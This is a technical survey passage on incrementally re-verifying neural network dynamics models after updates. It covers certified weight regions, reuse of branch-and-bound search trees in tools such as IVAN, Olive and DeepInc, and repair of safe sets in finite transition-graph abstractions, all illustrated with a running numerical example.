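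A smaller box can be more useful than a larger one. In the example, the old graph also remains sound for weights in [0.4, 0.51] and biases in [0.06, 0.11]. This region has almost fourteen times the area of the earlier one, but it doesn't help if fitting the new data requires a weight above 0.51. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found in their experiments that the boxes allowing the most learning appeared early in the search, and that continuing it mostly widened the ranges of weights with little effect on the output. They therefore save boxes during the search and choose among them later.

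They tested the method on digit and object recognition, each divided into a sequence of tasks. The baselines included:

- ordinary gradient descent
- elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks
- learning without forgetting, which trains the new network to keep the old one's responses
- InterContiNet, an earlier method that also restricts weights to intervals.

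The new method was generally competitive with these baselines in average accuracy, and it also guaranteed a minimum accuracy. The guaranteed minimums are shown only in graphs, without exact values. In one object-recognition setting, the guaranteed minimum was lower than the accuracy the baselines achieved.

Keeping updates inside the region can make learning much harder. In one digit experiment, accuracy on the second task was only 0.20 with an ordinary box. It rose to 0.39 when the search kept 5% of the weights fixed, chosen for their importance to the first task. Accuracy reached 0.73 when the search used a small sample of data from the second task to leave room for the weights that task needed. A developer who can predict the next update can therefore choose a much better region. Training on two tasks took 43.18 s, including 12.92 s to find the region, compared with 16.08 s for ordinary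 gradient descent and 70.09 s for InterContiNet.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also fine-tuned classifiers that use the outputs of fixed language models. They trained a single layer to recognise hate speech in one dataset, computed a region of weights for that layer, and then updated the layer on five other datasets. The method guaranteed a useful minimum accuracy on the first dataset. Accuracy on the new datasets was sometimes slightly below the EWC baseline and sometimes equal or better.

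That arrangement suits the method because interval propagation becomes looser with depth. In a deep network, the search may have to narrow the ranges in the early layers so much that those layers are effectively frozen. This would seriously restrict a model whose early layers need to change most, as they did in Wei and Liu's motion predictor.

The guarantee is also statistical, since it covers the average error over a data distribution, estimated from N examples. For an error between 0 and 1 and a permitted failure probability β, the error bound computed on these examples must be at least √(ln(1/β)/(2N)) below δ. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, this margin is about 3.9 percentage points. A low average error does not ensure that a transition graph is sound, because some inputs can still have bad outputs, and even one state that makes an unlisted transition makes the graph unsound.

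### Safe regions for policies

A safety guarantee for every relevant state is possible when the states can be listed. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, apply locally invariant domains to reinforcement-learning policies, which are networks that choose an action in each state. Their method needs a function that marks every unsafe pair of state and action. It has three phases:

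1. List every state that has at least one unsafe action, together with its safe actions.
2. Find a large box of weights, centred on the current ones, within which the policy chooses a safe action in every listed state.
3. Train on the new task with the standard algorithm PPO, and return the weights to the box after each gradient step.

The best action can switch abruptly as the weights change, so the second phase uses action probabilities instead. If a state has m safe actions, the method requires their total probability to exceed m/(m + 1). At least one safe action then has a probability above 1/(m + 1), and the unsafe actions together have a probability below that, so the most likely action is safe. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the box may exclude some safe policies.

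Anisimov and colleagues tested the method in two small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake the agent must avoid holes in the ice, and in Poisoned Apple it must collect good apples and avoid bad ones. In the new task, the holes or the apples were in different places. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Measure | SafeAdapt | PPO without limits | PPO with EWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake: share of listed states with a safe choice, old task | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
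| Frozen Lake: share of safe episodes, old task | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Frozen Lake: reward, new task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple: share of listed states with a safe choice, old task | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Poisoned Apple: reward, new task | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.86 |

Here the restriction had no measurable effect on learning the new task. On a larger 8×8 Frozen Lake grid, it reduced the success rate on the new task to 0.88, compared with 1.00 for both alternatives. On the old task, the new policies still chose safe actions in all listed states, while the alternatives did so in 49% and 79% of them. The theory does not guarantee that the box contains a policy that performs well on the new task.

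### Writing the property for a transition graph

For a finite abstraction, the property would be that every output stays within the old successors. Let S(c, u) be the union of the cells that the graph lists as successors of cell c under action u. A region T of weights preserves the graph if

f_θ(x, u) lies in S(c, u) for every θ in T, every cell c, every action u and every x in c.

This use is inferred, since the experiments above cover classifiers, a motion predictor and policies. It would require two changes to the method of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues. First, the inputs would be whole cells instead of sample points, which interval propagation can handle. Second, the search would have to use the worst cell instead of the average, much as SafeAdapt uses the worst state. It could measure how far each box extends beyond its permitted successors and keep the largest distance at zero. The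 guarantee would then be deterministic.

The closest precedent is *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2021). A Bayesian neural dynamics model has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. Wicker and colleagues divide the state space into cells. For a given cell, they find boxes of weights for which every next state, allowing for bounded noise, lands in cells with a required level of safety. They use the total probability of these boxes to compute a lower bound on the chance of reaching a goal safely.

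Boxes of weights are computed separately for each cell. Keeping a whole graph requires the new weights to satisfy the condition for every cell, so a single cell with little slack can limit the entire region. In the running example, cell 3 alone limits the equal margin to 0.014.

A developer can get a larger region by adding transitions to the graph in advance, but the added transitions can invalidate some proofs. If the graph in the example also includes transitions from cell 1 to cell 2 and from cell 3 to itself, a margin of 0.06 works for both parameters. This allows weights from 0.44 to 0.56, which includes the earlier update to 0.56. The graph still proves that no path enters cell 4 from the other cells. It no longer proves that every path reaches cell 1 or 2 within two steps, because a path can now stay in cell 3.

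Finding the region may take far more computation than checking one update. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used 200 search steps for their digit classifiers. If each step covered every cell, the search would take at least as much work as recomputing all the boxes 200 times by interval propagation. The region would then have to cover hundreds of updates to save work. AdaJEPA can update its model twenty times in an episode, so it could make 200 updates in ten episodes. The search could take less work by using a sample of cells at each step, as long as the final check covers all of them. A region is also more likely to save work when the boxes need branch and bound, because recomputing them then takes longer.

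Sometimes a different organisation does the fine-tuning and doesn't want to reveal the new weights. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, provide cryptographic proofs that an update stays within a declared limit on its norm, its rank or the number of weights it changes. For a fine-tuned version of the language model GPT-2, the proof took 6.2 minutes to produce and 10.5 milliseconds to check.

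Such a proof does not establish how the model behaves, but a certified region could. No single weight can move further than the norm of the whole update, so a norm limit smaller than the distance from the original weights to the nearest side of the box would keep the new weights inside. This limit would be strict for a large network. The norm check is also probabilistic, and in tests it rejected 498 of 500 updates that were 1.5 times the permitted size.

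### When the world has changed

The main objection to keeping a model inside an old region is that the real system may have changed. Suppose the true system in the running example changes from 0.5x + 0.1 to 0.9x + 0.1. The state 0.74, in cell 3, now moves to 0.766, in cell 4. With the margin of 0.01, the model can predict at most 0.49 from that state, even with both parameters at their upper limits. The graph remains sound for the model, but it rules out a move from cell 3 to cell 4 that the real system now makes.

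This problem is worse for dynamics models than for most of the systems in these experiments. A classifier should still recognise old digits after learning new ones, and an agent may return to its old task. But a dynamics model should describe the world as it is now, so preserving its old transitions is useful only if they are still correct or the old conditions may return.

One reply is that the developer can use the region to tell when a new proof is needed. While the weights stay inside it, the developer can keep the graph. If training keeps pushing the weights against the region's limits and the prediction error remains high, the old graph probably no longer fits the real system, and the developer can stop relying on it and start a new verification. None of the experiments tested this use of the limits, and it depends on having enough new data from the states that matter.

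Another option is to move the region. Whenever the weights leave the old range, Wei and Liu build a new interval network around them. One version of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' method stores examples from earlier tasks. If accuracy on the new task is too low, it uses these examples to compute a new region around the latest weights, and training continues there. For an abstraction, the method would use the cells and their listed successors instead of stored examples.

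Re-centring helps when the old region was smaller than necessary, but it cannot preserve a transition graph that the new model violates. In the running example, with the bias fixed at its current value, moving the weight from 0.5 to 0.51 reduces the largest equal margin from 0.014 to 0.010. The margin falls to 0.006 at a weight of 0.52 and to zero at about 0.533, because the box of cell 3 then touches cell 3 itself. Beyond that weight, the developer has to add a transition before computing another region.

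Updates can also be constrained without a fixed region. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (2025) stores recent candidate updates with measurements of their safety and uses them to restrict the next update. The permitted set moves with the weights. For an abstraction, however, each measurement might require checking the new model against the whole graph, the work a certified region is meant to avoid.

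If a change affects only part of the state space, the developer may be able to keep the proof for the rest. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) does this when the set of unsafe states grows after deployment. It uses barrier certificates, which are functions whose values show that a system cannot enter unsafe states. The method divides the state space into an unaffected part and a part that needs repair, and adds conditions for trajectories that pass between them. It changes the certificate locally instead of forcing the system to fit the old one.

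## Reusing the verifier's search tree

When a cell fails the slack test, or the weights leave their certified region, the developer needs a new proof for the new model. A branch-and-bound verifier uses nearly half of its bound computations on subproblems that then have to be split further. After a small update, most of the same splits will probably still be useful, so the verifier can start from the final subproblems of the old proof and skip the ones that had to be split. It computes a new bound for each final subproblem, and the new proof does not rely on the old verdict.

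Wei and Liu used a simple version of this when they kept the old division of the inputs for their motion predictor.

### Turning successor boxes into queries

Verifiers of this kind prove linear properties of the output, which Ugare and colleagues write as CᵀY ≥ 0, where Y is the list of outputs and C is a list of coefficients. Each face of a box gives a property of this form. To show that coordinate i of the next state stays below b, the verifier proves that b minus output i is positive everywhere on the cell. C then has a single nonzero entry, −1, and the constant b can go into the bias of the last layer.

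It is better to check the new outputs against the block of listed successor cells than against the old successor box. The old box usually fits the old outputs closely, so a tiny update can push an output outside it without adding a transition. The block's faces are further out, and the old transitions remain sound if every new output stays inside them. This check takes two queries per coordinate for each cell and action, so the vehicle grid described earlier, with three coordinates and 1,000 cells, would need 6,000 queries per action.

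Each query has its own search tree. In many cells the first bound may be tight enough, so the tree is a single node with nothing to reuse.

In the running example, the queries for cell 3 are whether f(x) stays at or above 0.25 and whether it stays below 0.5. The loose interval method needed three cuts for the upper face, which left four pieces. Suppose the weight now changes from 0.5 to 0.52. The verifier goes straight to the four pieces:

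| Piece of cell 3 | Old upper bound | New upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.625 | 0.475 | 0.485 |
| 0.625 to 0.6875 | 0.475 | 0.4875 |
| 0.6875 to 0.71875 | 0.475 | 0.48875 |
| 0.71875 to 0.75 | 0.490625 | 0.505 |

Three pieces pass immediately. The last one needs another cut, which gives bounds of 0.489375 and 0.4975. The new proof takes six bound computations, compared with nine from scratch.

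### How IVAN works

IVAN, the tool that Ugare and colleagues built, also improves the tree before reusing it. It can work with input splits or neuron splits. The procedure has five steps:

1. Verify the original network, and store the search tree with the lower bound on CᵀY at each node.
2. Score each split by how much it raised the bound. The score is the smaller of the two increases, min(LB(left) − LB(parent), LB(right) − LB(parent)), so a split that helps only one side scores badly.
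3. Prune every split whose score is at or below a threshold θ. The parent takes over the later splits of one child, and the other child's subtree disappears. IVAN keeps the child whose bound was closer to the parent's, because its later splits are more likely to suit the parent.
4. Compute bounds for the new network at the leaves of the pruned tree.
5. Split further wherever a bound is still too loose. To choose the next neuron, IVAN combines the verifier's usual score H with the neuron's average score in the old proof, H_obs, as αH + (1 − α)(H_obs − θ), where α sets the weight of each.

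Ugare and colleagues illustrate the method on a small network with four hidden ReLUs and two inputs between 0 and 1. The property is that the output never falls below −14. The first bound misses this by 7, so the verifier has to split. They compare four ways of verifying the updated network:

| Method | Bound computations | New splits |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 9 | 4 |
| Start from the old leaves | 5 | 0 |
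| From scratch, with neurons ranked by their old scores | 5 | 2 |
| Start from the leaves of the pruned tree | 3 | 0 |

If the new proof needs the same tree, starting from the old leaves can save at most about half of the bound computations. A tree with L leaves has 2L − 1 nodes. A verifier that starts from scratch computes a bound at every node, while one that starts from the old leaves computes only L bounds. Larger savings require better splits. In the example, the split at the root had helped little, and removing it also removed two of the five leaves.

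### Why an outdated tree is safe to use

Every input falls on one side or the other of a neuron split, whatever the weights are. An update can move an input from one leaf to another, but the leaves still cover the whole cell. So if the verifier proves the property at every leaf with the new weights, the property holds on the whole cell.

Pruning doesn't change this, because removing a split removes an assumption, and the leaves below it then cover more inputs. Ugare and colleagues prove that IVAN is sound for any update that keeps the architecture, so a badly chosen tree can slow the proof but can't make it wrong. They also prove that IVAN is complete, since it can keep splitting until no neuron is undecided.

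By the same argument, the verifier could share trees between cells. A tree of neuron splits covers every input to the network, so the verifier could start a cell with its neighbour's tree, even while building the first graph. Input splits are specific to one cell, but the verifier could split the neighbouring cell in the same proportions. The IVAN experiments did not test either idea.

If a dynamics model uses a smooth activation function such as tanh, neuron splits can still tighten the bounds, but they no longer make the analysis exact. Input splits work with any activation function and suit dynamics models with only a few states and actions.

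### How far the last layer can move

If an update is small enough, the old tree needs no further splits. Ugare and colleagues prove a limit for updates that change only the weights of the last layer. The old tree proves the property for the new network whenever it did so for the old one, provided that the change has size at most

δ = |LB| / (‖C‖ × η).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- δ limits the Frobenius norm of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the weights.
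- LB is the lowest bound on CᵀY at any leaf, so for a proved property it is the margin by which the proof succeeded.
- ‖C‖ is the length of the coefficient vector C.
- η is the greatest length that the vector of values entering the last layer can have, according to the verifier's bounds.

The limit follows from the earlier norm bound for a last-layer change. Such a change can alter CᵀY by at most ‖C‖ × δ × η, which is no more than the margin.

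If LB = 0.2, ‖C‖ = 1.414 and η = 10, the limit is 0.2/(1.414 × 10), or about 0.014. This value of ‖C‖, the square root of 2, is typical of a classifier, where the property compares two outputs. For a face of a successor box, C has only one nonzero entry, of size 1, so ‖C‖ = 1 and the limit rises to 0.02.

That allowance covers the whole layer, which has 384 weights (64 inputs times six outputs). If they all change equally, each can change by only about 0.001. The theorem is stricter than necessary here, because only 64 of those weights affect any one coordinate. Counting only those 64 would allow each to change by 0.0025.

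Within this limit, the theorem guarantees that the property still holds, so there is no need to run the verifier. Comparing the update with the limit is a slack test with a norm bound, using the verifier's margin in place of the slack. Rerunning the tree is useful when the update exceeds the limit or changes earlier layers.

The same calculation works for cell 3 of the running example. The old proof had a margin of 0.5 − 0.490625 = 0.009375, and the inputs are at most 0.75, so the weight can rise by 0.0125 before the tree might need another split. The update to 0.52 raised the weight by more than this, and one piece did need another split.

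### Speedups after quantisation

Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN mainly on quantised networks, whose weights were rounded to 16-bit or 8-bit integers. On image classifiers with 512 to 9,508 neurons, the geometric mean speedup was 2.4x. The next table shows how much each part of the method contributed, as the ratio of total verification times. Each range covers five networks.

| Method | 16-bit weights | 8-bit weights |
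|---|---|---|
| Start from the old leaves | 1.02 to 2.51 | 0.75 to 1.27 |
| Rank neurons by their old scores | 1.51 to 2.71 | 1.13 to 1.64 |
| IVAN, with pruning | 1.87 to 4.43 | 1.25 to 2.02 |

Reusing the old scores usually helped more than reusing the old leaves. The gains were smaller with 8-bit weights, which change the network more. After larger random changes, IVAN was sometimes slower than verifying from scratch.

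Almost all the time saved was on hard problems. On the smallest digit classifier with 16-bit weights, 86 problems had trees of at most five nodes. They took a total of 19.06 seconds from scratch and 18.06 with IVAN. Another 12 problems had larger trees, and their total time fell from 160.39 to 22.81 seconds. The largest speedup was 43 times, on a problem where pruning reduced the tree from 345 nodes to 28.

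For the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, Ugare and colleagues report a geometric mean speedup of 3.8, and overall speedups of 9.5 for 16-bit weights and 3.1 for 8-bit weights. They do not explain the difference, but it probably comes from how the figures are averaged. For the image classifiers, they define the overall speedup as the total time from scratch divided by the total time with IVAN, which gives long proofs the most weight. The 9.5 figure fits this definition because, with 16-bit weights, the problems with trees of more than five nodes took 305 seconds from scratch and 32 seconds with IVAN.

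The geometric mean of speedups gives every problem the same weight. If one proof falls from 100 seconds to 10 and another stays at 1 second, the total time falls by a factor of 9.2, but the geometric mean is only 3.2. Total time is more useful to a developer who has to recheck a whole graph.

The ACAS Xu networks are the most similar to a dynamics model of all the networks in these tests. They have five inputs, and the verifier splits the input region, much as it would split a cell. But the properties cover large regions of the input space, and the trees averaged 285 nodes in the 16-bit tests. A grid cell is usually much smaller, so its tree may be too small for reuse to help. The saving for an abstraction would depend on how many cells have large trees, and no study seems to have measured this.

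Storage is a smaller concern. If all 6,000 trees for the vehicle grid had 285 nodes, the developer would store about 1.7 million nodes per action. Keeping only the larger trees would make sense, since reusing the smaller ones saves almost nothing.

Reusing an old solution is a poor substitute for reusing the search tree. General optimisation solvers can start from a solution to a similar problem, which helps them discard options that are no better. Ugare and colleagues tried this with the commercial solver Gurobi and found no significant speedup.

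### Checking likely counterexamples first

*Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Olive, which starts with the old leaves that seem most likely to contain a counterexample. If it finds one, it has disproved the property and can stop, whereas a proof has to cover every leaf.

The greedy version takes the deepest leaf first because the bounds there are tighter, so an apparent counterexample is more likely to be real. It breaks ties by taking the leaf where the old proof had the smallest margin. In an example with three small networks, verifying one of the updated networks took six bound computations from scratch, three with IVAN and one with Olive.

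The running example shows the same effect. If the weight changes to 0.56, f(x) no longer stays below 0.5 on cell 3. The two deepest pieces are 0.6875 to 0.71875 and 0.71875 to 0.75, and the second had the smaller margin, so Olive would check it first. That piece contains the state 0.75, which moves to 0.52 and so proves that the bound fails. IVAN's published algorithm would compute bounds for all four pieces before acting on any of the results.

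The old tree can also lead the search to the wrong leaf. To guard against this, a balanced version of Olive treats the choice of leaf as a multi-armed bandit problem. A leaf scores higher if it is deep, if its bound is far below zero, or if the search has rarely visited it. In the same small example, the greedy version needed six bound computations on the other updated network, and the balanced version needed four.

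Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on 1,445 problems. They produced 15 updated networks from five image classifiers by quantising them or removing up to 12% of their weights. The greedy version had a higher average speedup than IVAN on 14 of the 15 networks. It was between 1.75 and 34.89 times as fast as verification from scratch, compared with between 1.59 and 3.59 times for IVAN. On one problem, Olive was more than 400 times as fast as IVAN.

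These gains came from networks that violated the property. Where the property held, Olive and IVAN took about the same time, because both had to check every leaf. The averages also don't show that IVAN solved about 100 problems that verification from scratch could not finish within 1,000 seconds, while each version of Olive solved about 80.

After a small update to a dynamics model, most of the old transitions should still cover the new outputs, so most queries would succeed and Olive would save little compared with IVAN. Zhang and colleagues also chose problems whose old trees were fairly large, mostly between 100 and 500 nodes, and grid cells may not typically produce trees of that size.

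A counterexample ends the verification of a classifier, but for a successor box it shows that the graph lacks at least one transition. The developer still has to compute a new bound for that face of the box to find out how far the new outputs extend. The developer could also skip the search for a counterexample and add every transition that the verifier cannot rule out.

Olive's ordering is more useful for deciding quickly whether the old graph can still be used, because a single counterexample in any cell shows that the graph is no longer sound. The same idea could apply across cells, starting with those that have the least slack, which are cells 1 and 3 in the running example.

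### Rechecking old contradictions

A verifier can also reuse the reason each branch of the old proof failed to produce a counterexample. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Chi and colleagues, 2023) presents DeepInc, a solver that does this. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver tests whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all hold at once. Here the conditions describe the network, the permitted inputs and a violation of the property, so the property holds if no values satisfy them all.

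Each branch of the old proof ends with a linear equation that cannot be satisfied. Suppose the equation is y = 0.4a + 0.6b, with a at most 0.3 and b at most 0.2. Then y is at most 0.24, but a violation would require y ≥ 0.3, so the branch contains no counterexample. If an update changes the coefficients to 0.42 and 0.63 and the limits on a and b still hold, y is at most 0.252, which is still below 0.3, so the branch still contains no counterexample.

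For each branch, DeepInc stores the neuron splits, the position of the contradictory equation and the choice of variables in which the equations were written. After an update it proceeds as follows:

1. It applies the same neuron splits to the new network.
2. It rewrites the new network's equations in the same form, and finds the equation that corresponds to the old contradiction.
3. It uses linear programming to tighten the ranges of the variables in that equation.
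4. It checks whether the equation is still impossible to satisfy.

If the old network had a counterexample, DeepInc searches the branch that contained it, and then nearby branches.

Yang and colleagues report that DeepInc was faster than starting from scratch in most cases, by up to several orders of magnitude when the property held both before and after the change. That would be the usual case in an abstraction after a small update, so DeepInc might suit abstractions better than Olive does. DeepInc was slower in some cases, and in all of them Yang and colleagues found signs that a small change in the weights had substantially changed the network's behavior.

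Tang's I-IVAN, presented at the TASE conference in 2024, is a successor to IVAN. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes both tools as reusing the successful splits of an earlier proof.

### Templates

A template is a stored set of values at an intermediate layer of the network for which the property is already proved. To verify a new input region, the verifier computes bounds only up to that layer. If the bounds lie inside the template, the property holds for the new region.

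Cheng and Yan's stored layer sets work similarly, but each belongs to one input region. A template can serve many regions, so proving it once can be worth the effort. In an abstraction, cells with the same listed successors might share templates. None of the published tests used templates this way.

In the running example, the interval from 0.25 up to but not including 0.5 can serve as a template for the value entering the ReLU. The ReLU leaves any value in this interval unchanged, so the output lies in cell 2. For states in cell 3, the value ranges from 0.35 to 0.475 in the old model and from 0.36 to 0.49 after the update to 0.52. Both ranges are inside the template, so cell 3 still leads only to cell 2.

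This template stays valid after any update because no weights come after it. In a deeper network, the later layers may have changed too, so the verifier must prove that the template still guarantees the property before using it for every region that needs it.

FANC, an earlier tool from 2022, transfers templates from one network to another to verify several approximate versions of the same network. Ugare and colleagues note that it handles only certain kinds of image perturbation and relies on incomplete verifiers.

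### Conflicts learned on a fixed network

A conflict is a combination of neuron settings under which the verifier has ruled out any counterexample. For instance, it may have found that no counterexample has neuron 1 on and neuron 4 off. It can then discard any later subproblem with those two settings. In a subproblem where neuron 1 is already on, it can conclude that neuron 4 must be on too.

Elsaleh and colleagues keep these conflicts from one query to the next. They use a SAT solver, a program that tests whether a set of logical statements can all be true, to compare each new subproblem with the stored conflicts. They prove that a conflict remains valid when three conditions hold:

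- The network is unchanged.
- The new input region lies inside the old one.
- Every output that counts as a violation in the new query also counted as one in the old query.

The proof is by contradiction. If a counterexample to the new query had the forbidden settings, it would also be a counterexample to the old query, but the verifier had already ruled out any such counterexample.

They tested the method on three tasks, each of which sends many related queries about one network:

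| Task | Measure | Without reuse | With reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find how far a digit image can change safely | Mean time | 315.6 s | 233.5 s |
| Verify a spacecraft docking certificate by splitting the inputs | Mean time | 84.1 s | 43.9 s |
| Find which features of a traffic sign determine its label | Mean number of features | 848.52 | 844.21 |

The speedups for the first two tasks are 1.35 and 1.92. The docking task is more relevant here because it involves a dynamical system with four state dimensions. Each time a query timed out, the verifier halved the input region and passed the conflicts on to both halves.

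None of this covers a change in the weights. Suppose one neuron receives x − 0.6 and another receives 0.5 − x. They cannot both be on, because x would have to be at least 0.6 and at most 0.5, so the verifier may store this combination as a conflict. If fine-tuning changes the first expression to x − 0.48, both neurons are on for x between 0.48 and 0.5. A verifier that reused the old conflict would skip those inputs and might report a property as proved when one of them violates it.

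An old search tree doesn't carry this risk, because it only lists cases to check. A conflict is a claim that a case contains no counterexample. Whether that claim is true depends on the weights, so the verifier would have to recheck each conflict after an update before using it. Elsaleh and colleagues' tool can record every split that led to a finished branch, without reducing the list to the settings that matter. Rechecking a complete set of such conflicts would therefore be much the same as starting from the old leaves, as IVAN does.

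Conflicts could still save work while the new weights stay fixed. The developer could first check whether any output of the new model from a large region exceeds, say, 0.5. The resulting conflicts would be valid for every cell inside that region, including cells the developer later splits to get tighter successor boxes, as long as the face being checked is at 0.5 or higher. The next retraining would invalidate them, so they would help most with models that need many queries between updates.

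## Updating the transition graph and its safety proof

Once a cell fails the slack test and the verifier has computed a new successor box for it, the developer knows which transitions have changed but not whether the safety proof still holds. One view is that reuse should happen mainly in the finite graph, where the developer replaces the transitions of the affected cells, keeps all the others, and repairs the proof. The repair needs no further computation on the network, because the graph contains everything the proof depends on.

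### The safe set

When the system has several actions, a safety proof also yields a controller, a rule for which actions to permit in each cell. Hashimoto, Saoud and colleagues (2020), whose scheme for a model that keeps learning from data came up earlier, compute both with a standard algorithm:

1. Start with all the cells that are not forbidden.
2. Discard every cell that has no action whose listed successors all lie in the current set.
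3. Repeat step 2 until no more cells drop out.

The remaining cells form the safe set. From each of them, the controller has an action that keeps the system inside the set, whichever listed successor occurs. The safe set is a fixed point because applying step 2 again changes nothing. It is the greatest fixed point because it contains all the others. The running example has only one action. If cell 4 is forbidden, the algorithm starts with cells 1 to 3 and stops immediately because none of them leads to cell 4.

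The proof depends only on the permitted actions in the safe cells, so changes elsewhere cannot invalidate it. After an update, the developer can start by checking one permitted action in each safe cell. With 1,000 safe cells and five actions per cell, that means 1,000 checks instead of 5,000. The developer needs to check the other actions only where the chosen one is no longer safe, or to find the largest possible safe set.

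### Removing and adding transitions

If an update only removes possible outcomes of actions, the old safe set and its controller stay valid, because all remaining successors of each permitted action were already in the set. Both may be more restrictive than necessary, since a cell that was unsafe because of a single transition may now be safe.

Finding the larger set takes more work. Step 2 only discards cells, so starting it from the old safe set returns the same set. Adding cells that lead into the old set can also miss some safe cells. For example, suppose cells a and b lead to each other, and a also leads to a forbidden cell. If the update removes the transition to the forbidden cell, a and b become safe together, although neither leads into the old safe set.

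The algorithm therefore has to start again from all the allowed cells, but it can skip many checks. Hashimoto and colleagues store the set of cells that remained after each round of step 2. If the update only removed transitions, every cell in a round's stored set will also remain after that round in the new run, so the algorithm keeps those cells without checking them and tests only the rest.

If an update only adds possible outcomes, any set that is safe with the added transitions was also safe without them, so the new safe set lies inside the old one. The developer can therefore start step 2 from the old safe set and get the same result as starting from all the allowed cells. No cell of the new safe set drops out, because each has an action that keeps the system in that set.

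The check is very short if every transition added to a permitted action ends inside the old safe set, because no cell drops out and the proof is complete. Otherwise, some cells lose their last safe action, and the algorithm rechecks the cells that lead to them.

A developer can make any update take this form by using the enlarged boxes described earlier, which never remove a transition.

For plain safety, a warm start may help only modestly, because standard algorithms can find the safe set from scratch in time proportional to the number of transitions. This may be much less than the time needed to compute the boxes. Warm starts are more useful for very large graphs and for properties that take longer to solve.

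### Reaching a goal

A proof that the system reaches a goal works in the opposite direction. Hsu, Majumdar and colleagues (2018) explain in *Lazy Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis* that the algorithm starts with the goal cells and repeatedly adds cells from which some action is certain to lead into the current set. The result is the least fixed point that contains the goal.

If an update only removes outcomes, the old set remains valid, as it does for safety. Unlike for safety, the algorithm can continue from the old set, adding cells until it finds the exact new set.

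If an update only adds outcomes, the new set lies inside the old one, but checking that every successor is still in the old set is not enough. In the running example, with cells 1 and 2 as the goal, the old set contained all four cells. After the weight changes to 0.56, cell 3 leads to cells 2 and 3. Both are in the old set, so the check would pass, but a path can now stay in cell 3 forever without reaching the goal.

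To avoid this mistake, the developer can store each cell's rank, which is the largest number of steps the system may need to reach the goal from that cell. Cells 1 and 2 have rank 0, cell 3 has rank 1, and cell 4 has rank 2. The proof still holds if the permitted action in every cell outside the goal leads only to cells of lower rank.

Cell 3's new transition to itself breaks this rule. The algorithm then recomputes cell 3's rank as one more than the highest rank among its successors, which gives 2 the first time and 3 the second. Only two cells lie outside the goal, so a path without a loop can take at most two steps to reach it. A rank of 3 means there is a loop, so the algorithm sets the rank to infinity. Cell 4 leads to cell 3, so its rank becomes infinite too.

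Added outcomes can only raise ranks, so the algorithm can start from the old ones. The table summarises how to reuse the old result.

| Change | Staying safe | Reaching a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes only removed | Keep the old set, or start again to find a larger one | Keep the old set, or continue adding cells to it |
| Outcomes only added | Start from the old set and discard cells | Start from the old ranks and raise them |

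These rules assume the available actions stay the same. If an action disappears altogether, the controller has fewer choices, and the safe set can shrink.

### When an update does both

The update to 0.56 adds a transition from cell 3 to itself and removes the one from cell 4 to cell 2. The developer can handle such an update in two passes:

1. Add the new transitions and keep the outdated ones. The resulting graph is sound for the new model, and the developer can repair the old proof by discarding cells or raising ranks.
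2. Delete the outdated transitions and look for a larger safe set or a better controller.

The proof is valid after the first pass, so the developer can delay the second. Delaying it may help if training moves the weights back and forth, because a graph with both sets of transitions covers both models. After many different updates, however, the outdated transitions may rule out too many actions, and the developer will have to delete them.

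A transition from cell 3 to itself leaves the proof about cell 4 intact but breaks the proof that every path reaches cell 1 or 2 within two steps. Paths that reach those two cells still stay there. The second pass doesn't restore the broken proof, because the transition is real.

The updated model still satisfies the property. Its trajectories converge to the state where x = 0.56x + 0.1, which is about 0.227 and lies in cell 1, and they reach cell 1 or 2 within two steps. For instance, the state 1 moves to 0.66 and then to about 0.47. Of the states in cell 3, only those above about 0.714 remain there after one step. They land between 0.5 and 0.52, and the next step takes them below 0.4. The graph cannot show that they leave cell 3 on that second step because it treats all the states in the cell alike.

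The certificate that Peper and colleagues use for self-loops shows that every trajectory leaves cell 3 within two steps. The intersection of cell 3 with its successor box is [0.5, 0.52], and the successor box of that intersection is [0.38, 0.3912], which does not overlap cell 3. This restores the proof that every path reaches cell 1 or 2, but with a limit of three steps, because the graph still allows the path 4 → 3 → 3 → 2.

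Splitting cell 3 restores the original limit, provided the cut is in the right place:

| Cell | Successor box | Leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Lower part, 0.5 to 0.7 | [0.38, 0.492] | 2 |
| Upper part, 0.7 to 0.75 | [0.492, 0.52] | 2, lower part |
| Cell 4 | [0.52, 0.66] | Lower part |

Every path now reaches cell 2 within two steps. A cut at the midpoint, 0.625, would also remove the loop, but cell 4 could then lead to the upper part, so the limit would be three steps.

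Hsu and colleagues use this kind of local refinement throughout graph construction. They start with large cells and compute transitions for smaller ones only where the large cells are inconclusive. Local refinement matters more in higher dimensions, because halving the width of every cell in a six-dimensional grid produces 64 times as many cells, while splitting one cell in half adds only one.

### Graphs that improve as data arrive

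Much of the experimental evidence for repairing graphs comes from systems whose dynamics are partly or wholly unknown. More data about such a system can rule out transitions that previously seemed possible.

Hashimoto and colleagues study a system with a known part, an unknown part and bounded noise. They learn the unknown part with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction a variance. Under their smoothness assumptions, the true value lies within a computable range around the prediction. They intersect each new range with all the earlier ones, so the range never widens. Updates can therefore remove transitions from the graph but not add them, and the safe set never shrinks.

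Their method starts from a small region already known to be safe. The system explores using only permitted actions and favours those that lead to high-variance states. After each round, the method updates the graph and the safe set, and stops when the safe set no longer grows.

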